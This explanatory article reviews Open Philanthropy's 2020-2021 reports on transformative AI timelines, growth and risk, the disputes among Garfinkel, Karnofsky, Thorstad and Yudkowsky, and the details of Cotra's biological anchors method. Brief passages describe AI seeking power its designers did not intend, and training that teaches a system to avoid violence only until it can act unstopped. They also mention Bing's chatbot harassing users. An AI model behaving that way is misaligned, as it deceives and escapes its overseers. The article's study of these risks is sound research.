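# Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations of 2020 and 2021 and what their reviewers disputed

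## The complaint about unwritten arguments, and the reports that followed

In 2020 and 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a series of long reports on when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive, how it might affect economic growth, and how likely it was to end in catastrophe for humanity. It called the work "worldview investigations". A worldview investigation examines in writing a debatable belief that drives the organisation's choice of causes, so that outsiders can find fault with it. Staff members wrote the reports, and the organisation asked outside reviewers to comment.

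Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and described its mission as unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

AI was at first a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that about 5% of its grants went to AI risk, but still called it the leading grantmaker in the area (Garfinkel 2018, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, conference talk).

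Two years earlier, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was for years its chief executive, had surveyed other available funding. He knew of no private funder of similar size interested in the problem except Elon Musk, who was then putting his effort into OpenAI.

The sums have since grown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving as the biggest funder in the field, though the OpenAI Foundation is about to start giving on a large scale. When one funder is that large, its staff's beliefs about AI, including mistaken ones, reach much of the field through its grants.

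### Garfinkel's complaint

Garfinkel gave his 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. His audience largely shared his concerns. He noted that only a small portion of individual members' donations went to AI risk, but that the movement's career advisers often recommended the area, and quite a few people had changed careers or were thinking of it. He wanted to know whether the reasons that first drew people to the area still held.

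He began with the simplest argument for working on AI, that it must be worthwhile because AI will change the world enormously. He agreed that AI will do so but denied that the conclusion follows. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could probably have done little to make it turn out better for people today. Someone trying to help future generations needs leverage, meaning a chance to push events onto a lastingly better course, and a hugely important development can offer none.

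That left more specific worries, such as that AI might make war between great powers more likely, or that bad decisions about its design and governance might become permanent. Garfinkel thought the first was plausible but badly under-researched. He thought the second was hard to argue for, because history offers few examples of decisions that stayed fixed for centuries and whose effects anyone could have judged in advance. He spent longest on accidents, particularly the idea that an AI system outside its designers' control might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction or permanent disempowerment.

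The detailed case for that idea came mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and from earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the standard story, a single system jumps far ahead of every other system and every human being. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it pursues the goal so literally that it ruins everything else. Garfinkel doubted the story at several points. He saw no clear reason to expect the massive jump in one system's abilities that it requires. In the story, the designers build a capable system and then give it a goal, whereas in machine learning the developers supply the goal, or some form of feedback, and the system becomes capable by training on it. The story also relies on the difficulty of stating human preferences precisely, but developers had already trained systems to recognise faces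 and fly helicopters, and nobody can state precisely how to do those things either.

He also complained that the literature as a whole was small, mostly predated the rise of deep learning, and had received almost no serious criticism. Many AI researchers dismissed the worry, but hardly any sceptical expert had written a point-by-point account of the mistakes in the arguments.

In July 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released a much longer interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel no longer accepted most of the arguments that had been worked out at length, but he found some newer ones more plausible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe even if progress was gradual. Others had argued that training might produce a system whose goals differ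 from the ones its developers were selecting for. Hardly anyone had worked out the newer arguments he was inclined to accept. Much of the material was "a couple of blog posts written in the past year", and he would not have felt comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers on that basis.

He did not claim to have refuted the conclusion. A mathematical proof with a bad assumption and a missing step fails as written, but the theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the proof. Even so, the probability he assigned to an existential accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten.

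Garfinkel wanted longer and more rigorous treatments of the arguments, and he gave Lempel and colleagues an example. The economist Robin Hanson had read one of Christiano's posts as a claim about the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interest when you cannot fully monitor their work. Hanson objected that nothing in the economics literature on the problem suggests that a smarter agent is a worse one. Christiano replied, but the discussion soon trailed off. Garfinkel thought that if people were going to base the case for existential risk on this framing, someone should read that literature and find out whether Hanson had described the argument fairly. He thought even a blog post of twenty pages instead of ten would be an improvement.

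He also wanted people to publish the views they had kept in private documents. AI safety researchers differed a good deal in how they understood the risk, and many of their reasons existed only in their heads or in "private Google docs". Writing an argument down tends to expose gaps its author had not noticed, and publishing it brings objections from strangers. Newcomers who spotted a hole in an argument kept quiet because they could not tell whether an unpublished memo already addressed it. Others took the silence as a sign that someone had checked the arguments thoroughly. Lempel compared the result to an information cascade, in which each person relies on the apparent confidence of the rest.

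These, together with the point-by-point criticism discussed in the 2018 talk, make a fair set of tests for anything published afterwards. They measure how well people had argued for a belief in public, which Garfinkel kept separate from whether the belief was true or the money was well spent. He supported further growth in AI safety research. In 2018 he estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on the technical or governance problems with the very long term in view. He knew of no cause, AI included, that offered high assurance of lasting benefit, but he thought a plausible chance of it was enough to put AI well ahead of most alternatives. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion after the interview came out, he allowed that the movement might have made "pretty much the right prioritization decisions" despite serious errors in its reasoning,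 because the area had been so neglected. He added that getting the right answer from badly calibrated views should still make people nervous.

Some participants disputed Garfinkel's account of the history. The writer Wei Dai pointed out that he and others had raised problems with the classic arguments years before on LessWrong, an online forum. Garfinkel agreed that good criticisms existed, and named Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace as earlier critics, but he wondered why they had had so little influence. Another commenter did not remember the recent change of mind Garfinkel described. This commenter recalled that by the summer of 2017 staff at key organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture, about a year before the change appeared in published writing. That recollection counts against the idea that everyone had been deferring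 to a single book. It also supports the complaint about private arguments, because it describes insiders moving to a new case for the same priority well before outsiders could read it.

### Open Philanthropy's plan of 2019

Karnofsky had conceded a similar point about his own organisation in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More concretely, AI would very likely qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drove such a transition, or if it could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016. An AI-centred technology such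 as advanced surveillance could also qualify if it became the main driver of such a transition.

"Transformative AI" is a deliberately looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means an AI that can do essentially any cognitive task a human can. A system that transformed a few branches of science but could do little else might count as transformative without being AGI.

In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, which is why the date 2036 recurs throughout Open Philanthropy's later work. He called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. In his companion post on the philanthropic case, he wrote that if the chance of transformative AI in that period were negligible, the cause would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

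Karnofsky himself said that the public evidence for the estimate was thin. He cited a survey of AI researchers whose median answer gave a 10% chance by 2024 of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. But he suspected that the respondents were answering off the cuff, and he put more weight on long discussions with a small group of technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all early-career researchers and friends of his. They had been drawing up a list of the main unsolved problems in AI, which did not seem especially long to them. Karnofsky did not publish the list. He wrote that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations", and that the only way he could see for an outsider to reach the same view of those problems was to become an expert or build up a similar trust in experts.

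That was a candid thing for a funder to publish, but critics could dispute only the survey, not the advisers' list, which mattered more.

In April 2019, Karnofsky announced the remedy in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. A new research function would identify debatable views that played a key role in Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, put "concentrated effort" into examining the arguments for and against them, and produce resources that set out both sides. His example was the view that there was a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. He had not settled on a format for the resources, which might be staff reports with easily traced reasoning, papers by contractors, or recorded conversations. He wanted them to make the organisation's views easier for outsiders to understand and criticise. He said it would be a major benefit if the work changed either Open Philanthropy's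 views or those of people who disagreed.

He hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020, "not necessarily public-ready", and a plan for enlarging the team, which Nick Beckstead led. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy would probably avoid major growth in its total giving.

The plan addresses Garfinkel's complaint closely, but he and Karnofsky were both close to the same debate and probably noticed the same weakness independently. Garfinkel's interview came too late to have prompted the plan. It was released fifteen months after the plan, and Garfinkel said then that he had recorded it about a year earlier, around the middle of 2019. His talk came before the plan, but the plan doesn't mention it, and Karnofsky's remarks in 2016 are enough to explain why he wanted the work done.

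Garfinkel and Karnofsky had noticed the lack of written arguments on slightly different questions. Garfinkel granted that AI would probably transform the world at some point, but he doubted whether it would do so through a catastrophic accident and whether anyone could usefully intervene. Karnofsky's example concerned when AI would transform the world.

### What the team managed to write

A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that he had expected the work to be hard and that it had still been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions spanned several academic fields, and no field's methods suited them. An analyst had to learn several large literatures without hope of becoming an expert in any, collect comments from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions to study closely and which to look at only briefly. The closest thing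 to a finished public example was an older report on moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake.

The team had started on a range of questions about AI risk. As it raised its estimates of how long the work would take, it dropped all of them except whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. This question is about timelines, which are probability distributions over the year in which transformative AI or AGI arrives. Three drafts were at a late stage. The team had added one person, Tom Davidson, and Karnofsky still found it very hard to hire in this area.

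The choice made some sense, since Karnofsky had singled out this belief in 2016 as raising the cause's priority. It also delayed the question on which Garfinkel had pressed hardest. In the same update, Karnofsky described the investigations as crucial to deciding how the organisation would divide its capital between work aimed at the long-term future and work with nearer benefits. He thought it reasonably likely that the long-term side would get more than half.

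The reports came out over the following months. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed three public reports on the likelihood of transformative AI: Joseph Carlsmith's on the computing power of the human brain, Ajeya Cotra's draft on timelines, and Davidson's on forecasting AGI with very little technical information. He also listed David Roodman's study of past and future economic growth, which he thought might inform funding priorities. The team had by then turned to the risks from AI, and Karnofsky expected at least two more reports on transformative AI in 2021. Davidson's report on AI and economic growth and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI followed that year.

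| Year | Author | Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | David Roodman | What does the long history of economic growth suggest about its future? | Growth has sped up over the millennia, and the same pattern, if it continued, would take it far beyond modern rates |
| 2020 | Joseph Carlsmith | How much computing power does it take to match the human brain? | Four methods of estimating it give a rough range, with no single figure |
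| 2020 (draft) | Ajeya Cotra | When could someone afford to train transformative AI? | Quite possibly within a few decades, as algorithms improve, computation gets cheaper and budgets grow |
| 2021 | Tom Davidson | What does the record of past research efforts suggest about the arrival of AGI? | A chance within the next few decades that is too large to dismiss |
| 2021 | Joseph Carlsmith (shorter version 2023) | Could AI systems that seek power cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes; to build agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire" |
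| 2021 | Tom Davidson | Could advanced AI make economic growth many times faster? | Plausibly, by 2100, if AI can replace human workers in most jobs |

These are the conclusions of individual authors. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a later guide to most of the reports, says that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagree with one another.

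The reports do fit together as parts of one argument, though. Carlsmith's study of the brain provides a figure in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a measure of computing speed. Cotra uses that figure to help estimate training compute, the total computation needed to train a transformative model. People call her starting points biological anchors because they come from biology. She then estimates when a company or government could pay for that much computation, which gives her a timeline. Davidson's first report bases its timeline on how often comparable research efforts have succeeded, leaving aside how AI works, so it can serve as a rough check on Cotra's answer.

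The two studies of growth bear on whether such AI would matter as much as the word "transformative" implies. Davidson's second report defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product of at least 30% a year. Roodman's work on the long historical record affects how strange such a rate should seem. Carlsmith's report considers whether powerful AI could lead to disaster by seeking power, which here means acquiring or keeping resources, influence or freedom of action in ways its designers did not intend.

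To act on all this, a funder must also accept that money spent now would reduce the danger. In 2016 Karnofsky judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and wrote that tractability had long been his biggest reservation about AI. Tractability is close to what Garfinkel meant by leverage. All six reports bear on importance, but none focuses on tractability.

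## Three views of what the reports achieved

People who have looked back on the reports disagree about their value, even when they share the worry about AI. Karnofsky thought the reports had turned hunches into arguments outsiders could attack, and that the arguments had held up. Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad think people in the field still rely on personal judgment at the steps that matter most, and Thorstad wants the arguments to go through academic journals. Yudkowsky believes Open Philanthropy's numbers were badly wrong and that its money and reputation gave them undeserved authority.

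### Arguments that outsiders could attack

Karnofsky gave the fullest defence in his September 2021 essay *AI Timelines*. The essay was part of a series in which he argued that this could be the most important century in human history, because transformative AI might arrive soon. He reminded readers that his own organisation had produced many of the reports he relied on.

By his account, he and some colleagues had suspected for several years that the hypothesis was true and wanted to look for fatal flaws before acting on it much. They first talked to AI researchers and economists, but the conversations did not get far. He and his colleagues had picked up the arguments mostly from other people, had not checked many of the underlying facts, and could not state the case clearly or fully enough to give anyone "a fair chance to shoot it down". The reports and their outside reviews were meant to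 fix these problems.

The reports gave critics specific numbers to dispute. Karnofsky collected these numbers, along with the results of a survey of AI researchers, and gave his own overall estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
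| Davidson's record of past research efforts | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |

The rows measure slightly different things. The survey asked about "human-level machine intelligence", and respondents who saw a differently worded question gave much later dates. Karnofsky's overall figures are close to Cotra's and far above Davidson's because he used Davidson's work for a different purpose, as evidence about the burden of proof. People have been trying to build such AI for only a short time and their investment is rising fast, so he argued that nobody should be very surprised if they succeed soon. He used the two studies of growth in the same way. Roodman's projection of the historical trend implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, and Davidson found no good reason in economics to dismiss transformative AI this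 century. If these studies are right, a sceptic cannot reject the forecast just because it sounds outlandish.

Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's draft, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics who study probability and uncertainty reviewed his report on past research efforts. Neuroscientists commented on Carlsmith's study of the brain before Open Philanthropy had a process for publishing reviews, so it published notes on more than twenty conversations with experts. Nobody had reviewed Roodman's study or a report on past predictions about AI, though much of Roodman's analysis reappears in Davidson's report on growth. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers had disagreed significantly, but he did not think any had found a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a later exercise in structured criticism,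 largely supported him. It found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two.

Karnofsky's essay does not cover Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, but Open Philanthropy treated that report in much the same way. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his premises, and the outside reviewers included Garfinkel and Thorstad.

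Karnofsky conceded that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and that no field of experts on the question existed. He did not claim that experts now agreed with him. He also did not want to leave the forecast to AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar energy firms or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, he argued, but forecasting is different from building the technology.

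Karnofsky still thought it would be a mistake to wait for a consensus. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist, he argued, it would be a very bad idea to spend decades building the field before trying to cut emissions. Someone who ignores every hypothesis that lacks expert consensus will also never be among the first to act on a true one. And if there were a devastating rebuttal to the case for AI, the people capable of writing it might be ignoring the subject because they found it silly. He argued that more attention to the hypothesis would bring more critics, and invoked Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.

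On this account, a report can be worth publishing even if it is wrong. Two months later, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky said he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out in Cotra's method but still found the method useful. He thought the larger hypothesis had survived the reviews, and he believed it more strongly than before.

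### What still rests on judgment

Garfinkel had been among those asking for longer and more careful arguments, and Carlsmith's report was one. In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he recommended it as "the single best piece of writing on AI risk". He was then acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and had written thirty pages of reviewer's comments on the report.

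Garfinkel agreed that people had fleshed out the arguments since 2016, but he still did not find them extremely strong. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits, in per cent, and did not have much faith in that number either. He told Hear This Idea that the method for forming a view about AI is "extremely unclear". With a coin toss, a reasonable person starts at about 50% for heads. With AI, nobody knows what probability to start from or which past events to compare the situation with, and it is just as hard to decide how far later evidence should move the estimate. For example, Garfinkel did not know how much weight to give an analogy with human evolution, or the recent case of Microsoft's Bing chatbot harassing users over whether the second *Avatar* film was out yet. People who answer such questions differently can reach very different estimates,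 and no agreed method exists for showing which of them has gone wrong.

Garfinkel gave an example of a step on which a great deal depends. Developers increasingly train AI systems on human feedback, and they can penalise a system whenever it does something violent or deceptive. This might give the system a general aversion to violence, or it might teach the system to avoid violence only until it can do enormous damage without being stopped. Garfinkel thought people dismissed the benign outcome too quickly. Most human beings strongly dislike killing, although killing sometimes benefited their ancestors. But evolution also produced some people who lack that aversion, and a few who care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted from the way natural selection works. He found this record partly reassuring but could not draw a firmer conclusion. Writing out the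 premises lets a reader see where this step enters the argument, but the probability assigned to it is still a matter of judgment.

In an interview with Hear This Idea, Garfinkel also explained why he expected early estimates of a risk to be too high. By chance, some risks will look alarming on the few facts gathered so far. For example, someone who hears that bees pollinate crops and are dying at an alarming rate may fear that their extinction would cause a global disaster, and learn only after more reading that most of the world's food does not depend on them. Garfinkel said that people who study threats to humanity's survival had become less worried that climate change and nuclear war were such threats after looking into them more closely. He expected the same to happen with AI, though he gave perhaps a 10% chance that further work would show the arguments for concern to be very strong.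 He still thought that people who care about the long-term future should probably put risks from AI first.

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, is more sceptical. He once held a research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has links to effective altruism, and he admires the movement's work on poverty and disease. He criticises standards of evidence across the whole field. Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, asked him why he often declines to speculate about what advanced AI might do. He replied that a forecast reflects random error and the biases of the forecaster and the forecaster's community, as well as the truth. When the question is very hard and the forecasters mostly talk to one another, he said, almost everything in the forecast is noise, and a rational listener should ignore nearly all of it. He did not expect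 listeners to do so, because they would assume that an expert who offers a number has reasons for it.

He thought he could see this happening in the community, where people's estimates of how likely various things were to kill everyone had shifted together by orders of magnitude. When Pierson and Gibert asked how much of his disagreement with the community came down to priors, the probabilities people hold before they look at the evidence, he answered that all of it did. He said that within an hour of sitting down with effective altruists, both sides usually agree that the evidence is thin. He then calls the claims crazy, the effective altruists call them plausible, and the discussion reaches a point "where reasons run out".

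Thorstad wants people who hold these views to write serious papers and get them through expert review at good journals. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that requests to answer forum posts, blog posts and online chats had frustrated him. He wrote a paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence, because Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers had defended it in print. He declined to address the claim that advanced AI, if humanity survives it, will remove the other threats to human survival. The longest written defence of that claim he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

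Commissioned reviews of the kind Karnofsky described do not meet this standard, because a reviewer hired by a funder can object to a paper but cannot refuse to publish it, as a journal editor can. Thorstad thinks the standard matters because of the money involved. He told Into AI Safety that arguments about existential risk from AI have helped to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from work such as saving lives for about $5,000 each.

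Journals have been reluctant to publish even criticism of this work. Two had rejected Thorstad's own paper on arguments about power-seeking AI. He read Pierson and Gibert a note from one editor, who described the material under discussion as running from "silly napkin math to speculative metaphysics" and worried that publishing a rebuttal would lend it legitimacy. Pierson objected that philosophers ought to examine ideas that influence how billions of dollars are spent. Thorstad agreed that someone should and said that was why he wrote a blog, but he shared the editor's low opinion of the work.

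### Mistaken numbers with money behind them

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that began working on the dangers of AI long before Open Philanthropy did and has received grants from it. In December 2025, he asked insiders to correct his view of the funder's history before he published a longer critique. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, especially in Oxford, had held bad beliefs about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin everything. He wrote that these beliefs "were in control of funding" and that their holders had promoted them in public at the expense of saner ones.

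He gave two of the reports as examples. In 2020 Cotra had put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, and as he remembered it, the leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected a longer wait. Carlsmith had put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%, and Yudkowsky accused him of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Yudkowsky uses this name for the mistake of dividing an event into many stages, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying, which makes almost any event look unlikely. People who do this tend to forget that the later stages may be much more likely once the early ones have happened, and that the event could come about by another route.

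Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the organisation's thinking, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those views. People later objected that neither report was an official position and that staff disagreed among themselves. This did not persuade him, because he thought an organisation could listen politely to dissenters without letting them decide anything. He said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people who expected AI sooner and thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Some respondents said that its grants had targeted earlier dates than Cotra's median.

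Yudkowsky did not think it helped that Open Philanthropy had also spoken publicly of a 10% chance by 2036. He asked readers to imagine a steamship that has hit an iceberg. One passenger is shouting at the others to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit says that, in his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week, which might well force many passengers to swim. He has conceded that there is a danger, but everyone who trusts him because of his suit will stay on deck. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the careful probabilities that Karnofsky offered as an invitation to critics did harm because they sounded responsible.

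In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra because it had sponsored and cited her work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had set out his objections to her method in December 2021, but he thought they had made almost no difference to the organisation. He also argued that a funder that tells researchers the danger is probably distant and survivable tends to get papers that do more harm than good. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* that Cotra's draft report, though labelled informal, might be "kind of formal" because it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

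### Where the accounts conflict

Thorstad and Yudkowsky both think people gave numbers like these too much weight, but Thorstad believes the danger is much smaller than the field supposes and Yudkowsky believes it is much greater. Better peer review would not satisfy Yudkowsky if the reviewers shared Thorstad's starting point.

How much the reports achieved depends largely on whether the timeline models match reality. Karnofsky can accept that Cotra's method has many faults as long as it gives a rough idea of when to start worrying. Yudkowsky considered the method invalid from the start, and Thorstad's account of forecasting suggests that the method's output would be mostly noise.

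Another dispute is whether the case for explosive growth withstands economists' objections. Karnofsky relied on that case to show that his forecast was not too strange to take seriously. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that writers who predict runaway progress in AI often assume that the returns to research will hold steady or even increase, a view that mainstream social scientists do not share. He acknowledged on Into AI Safety that people at Open Philanthropy, among others, had tried to build models to answer his objection.

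They also disagree about Carlsmith's estimate. Yudkowsky says that multiplying the premises' probabilities biases the result downwards. If so, the report understates the risk however carefully Carlsmith chose each figure. Garfinkel, whose own estimate was about as low, was more concerned with how anyone could justify the figures.

It is unclear whether the reports influenced anything. Yudkowsky's charge holds only if the reports, or the beliefs they expressed, influenced where money and attention went. Karnofsky defended them as a way for Open Philanthropy to find out if it was wrong, but the only change of mind he described was becoming more confident.

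## How the biological anchors report forecast transformative AI

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI). She started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power. Open Philanthropy published his report in September 2020, the same month she released her draft.

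### Matching a human brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. That amount may be far more than the minimum needed. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. An engineer may work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the job of the steel, but someone could still find a design that uses fewer.

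Carlsmith used four methods and trusted the mechanistic method most. It estimates the computation needed to simulate the signals that brain cells send one another. Whatever happens inside a cell matters only if it changes those signals, so a simulation can leave out most of the biology. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Simulating whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. He was less sure how much computation is needed to simulate learning, meaning the changes that experience makes to synapses and cells, but thought it plausibly fell within the range too. He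 expected the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. An image-recognition network of the time used about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain does comparable work, and how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person. These guesses, which he called "very made-up", gave a range from 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Similar estimates based on the retina ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on which model of the retina he used.

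The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, an ideal computer could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of the kind that ordinary computers perform. The brain could exceed this bound if it computes in a way that erases fewer bits, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement was far lower. His last method infers computing power from how quickly the brain moves information. He reported two such estimates, one of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less and one of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but had not checked either.

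Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Hardware capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already existed in 2020. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a $10,000 graphics processor could perform about 10¹⁴.

Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, began from arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016. He consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists, and relied on them where published research gave no answer, for instance on whether a simple model of a neuron captures everything that matters. He gave weight to their intuitions and to factual claims he had not verified. The published notes of these conversations include Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020),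 in which Kaplan, a physicist, discusses applying Landauer's principle to the brain. The experts disagreed with one another, and Carlsmith warned that they were not a representative sample and that his way of finding them probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

### The cost of finding the program

Long before the report, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others had forecast AI by trying to predict when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap. These forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030. In 2021, Cotra told Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that she thought this was too early because the forecasts underestimated the computation needed to find a program for the computer to run. In machine learning, developers find the program by training, which means running a system over and over and adjusting it. This can take far more computation than running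 the finished program. In an example Carlsmith gives, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

Filan asked Cotra why she had not simply extrapolated from AI's past achievements. Cotra replied that nobody agrees on what to plot. She had heard some people say that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others said that AI had mastered vision, hearing, movement and language, so it needed only a few more years to put them together. Computation is easier to plot because it comes in units that people can count.

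She also needed a more exact target than "transformative". She pictured a single trained model that, if many copies of it went to work, would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She thought a virtual worker that could do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough, and that something much less capable probably would not.

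Her central guess was that such a model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run at human speed, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. She explained the extra factor to Filan by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts. Eyes are smaller and sharper than cameras and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels capture more of the energy in sunlight than leaves do, but take far more resources to make. She supposed that AI designs in 2020 were a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than the brain, then subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not have to do everything a person can.

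For a neural network, Cotra estimated training compute with this formula:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training sets. Setting them takes K × P^α data points, where K and α come from theory and from how data requirements have grown with model size in practice. H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds.

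To illustrate the formula, she estimated the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She gave it 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, somewhat smaller than a mouse brain. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it would need about 65 billion data points. If each data point is an hour of play, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost around $200 million at 2020 prices, so she was not surprised that nobody had trained one.

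Cotra expected a transformative model to have many more parameters than existing networks, which perform roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a model would have to process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

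### Horizon length

Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the length of a data point, H, which she calls the effective horizon length. It is roughly how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She gave several examples in her interview with Filan. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked at once. A model playing StarCraft, a strategy game, may get no feedback until it wins or loses ten minutes later. A student may spend an hour on a mathematics problem before looking up the answer. Natural selection takes longer still, because an animal has to live for years before it reproduces or fails to.

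In the formula, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much training compute. Cotra thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, so she split the neural-network estimate into three. The short horizon runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, the medium from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from about 12 days to about 32 years.

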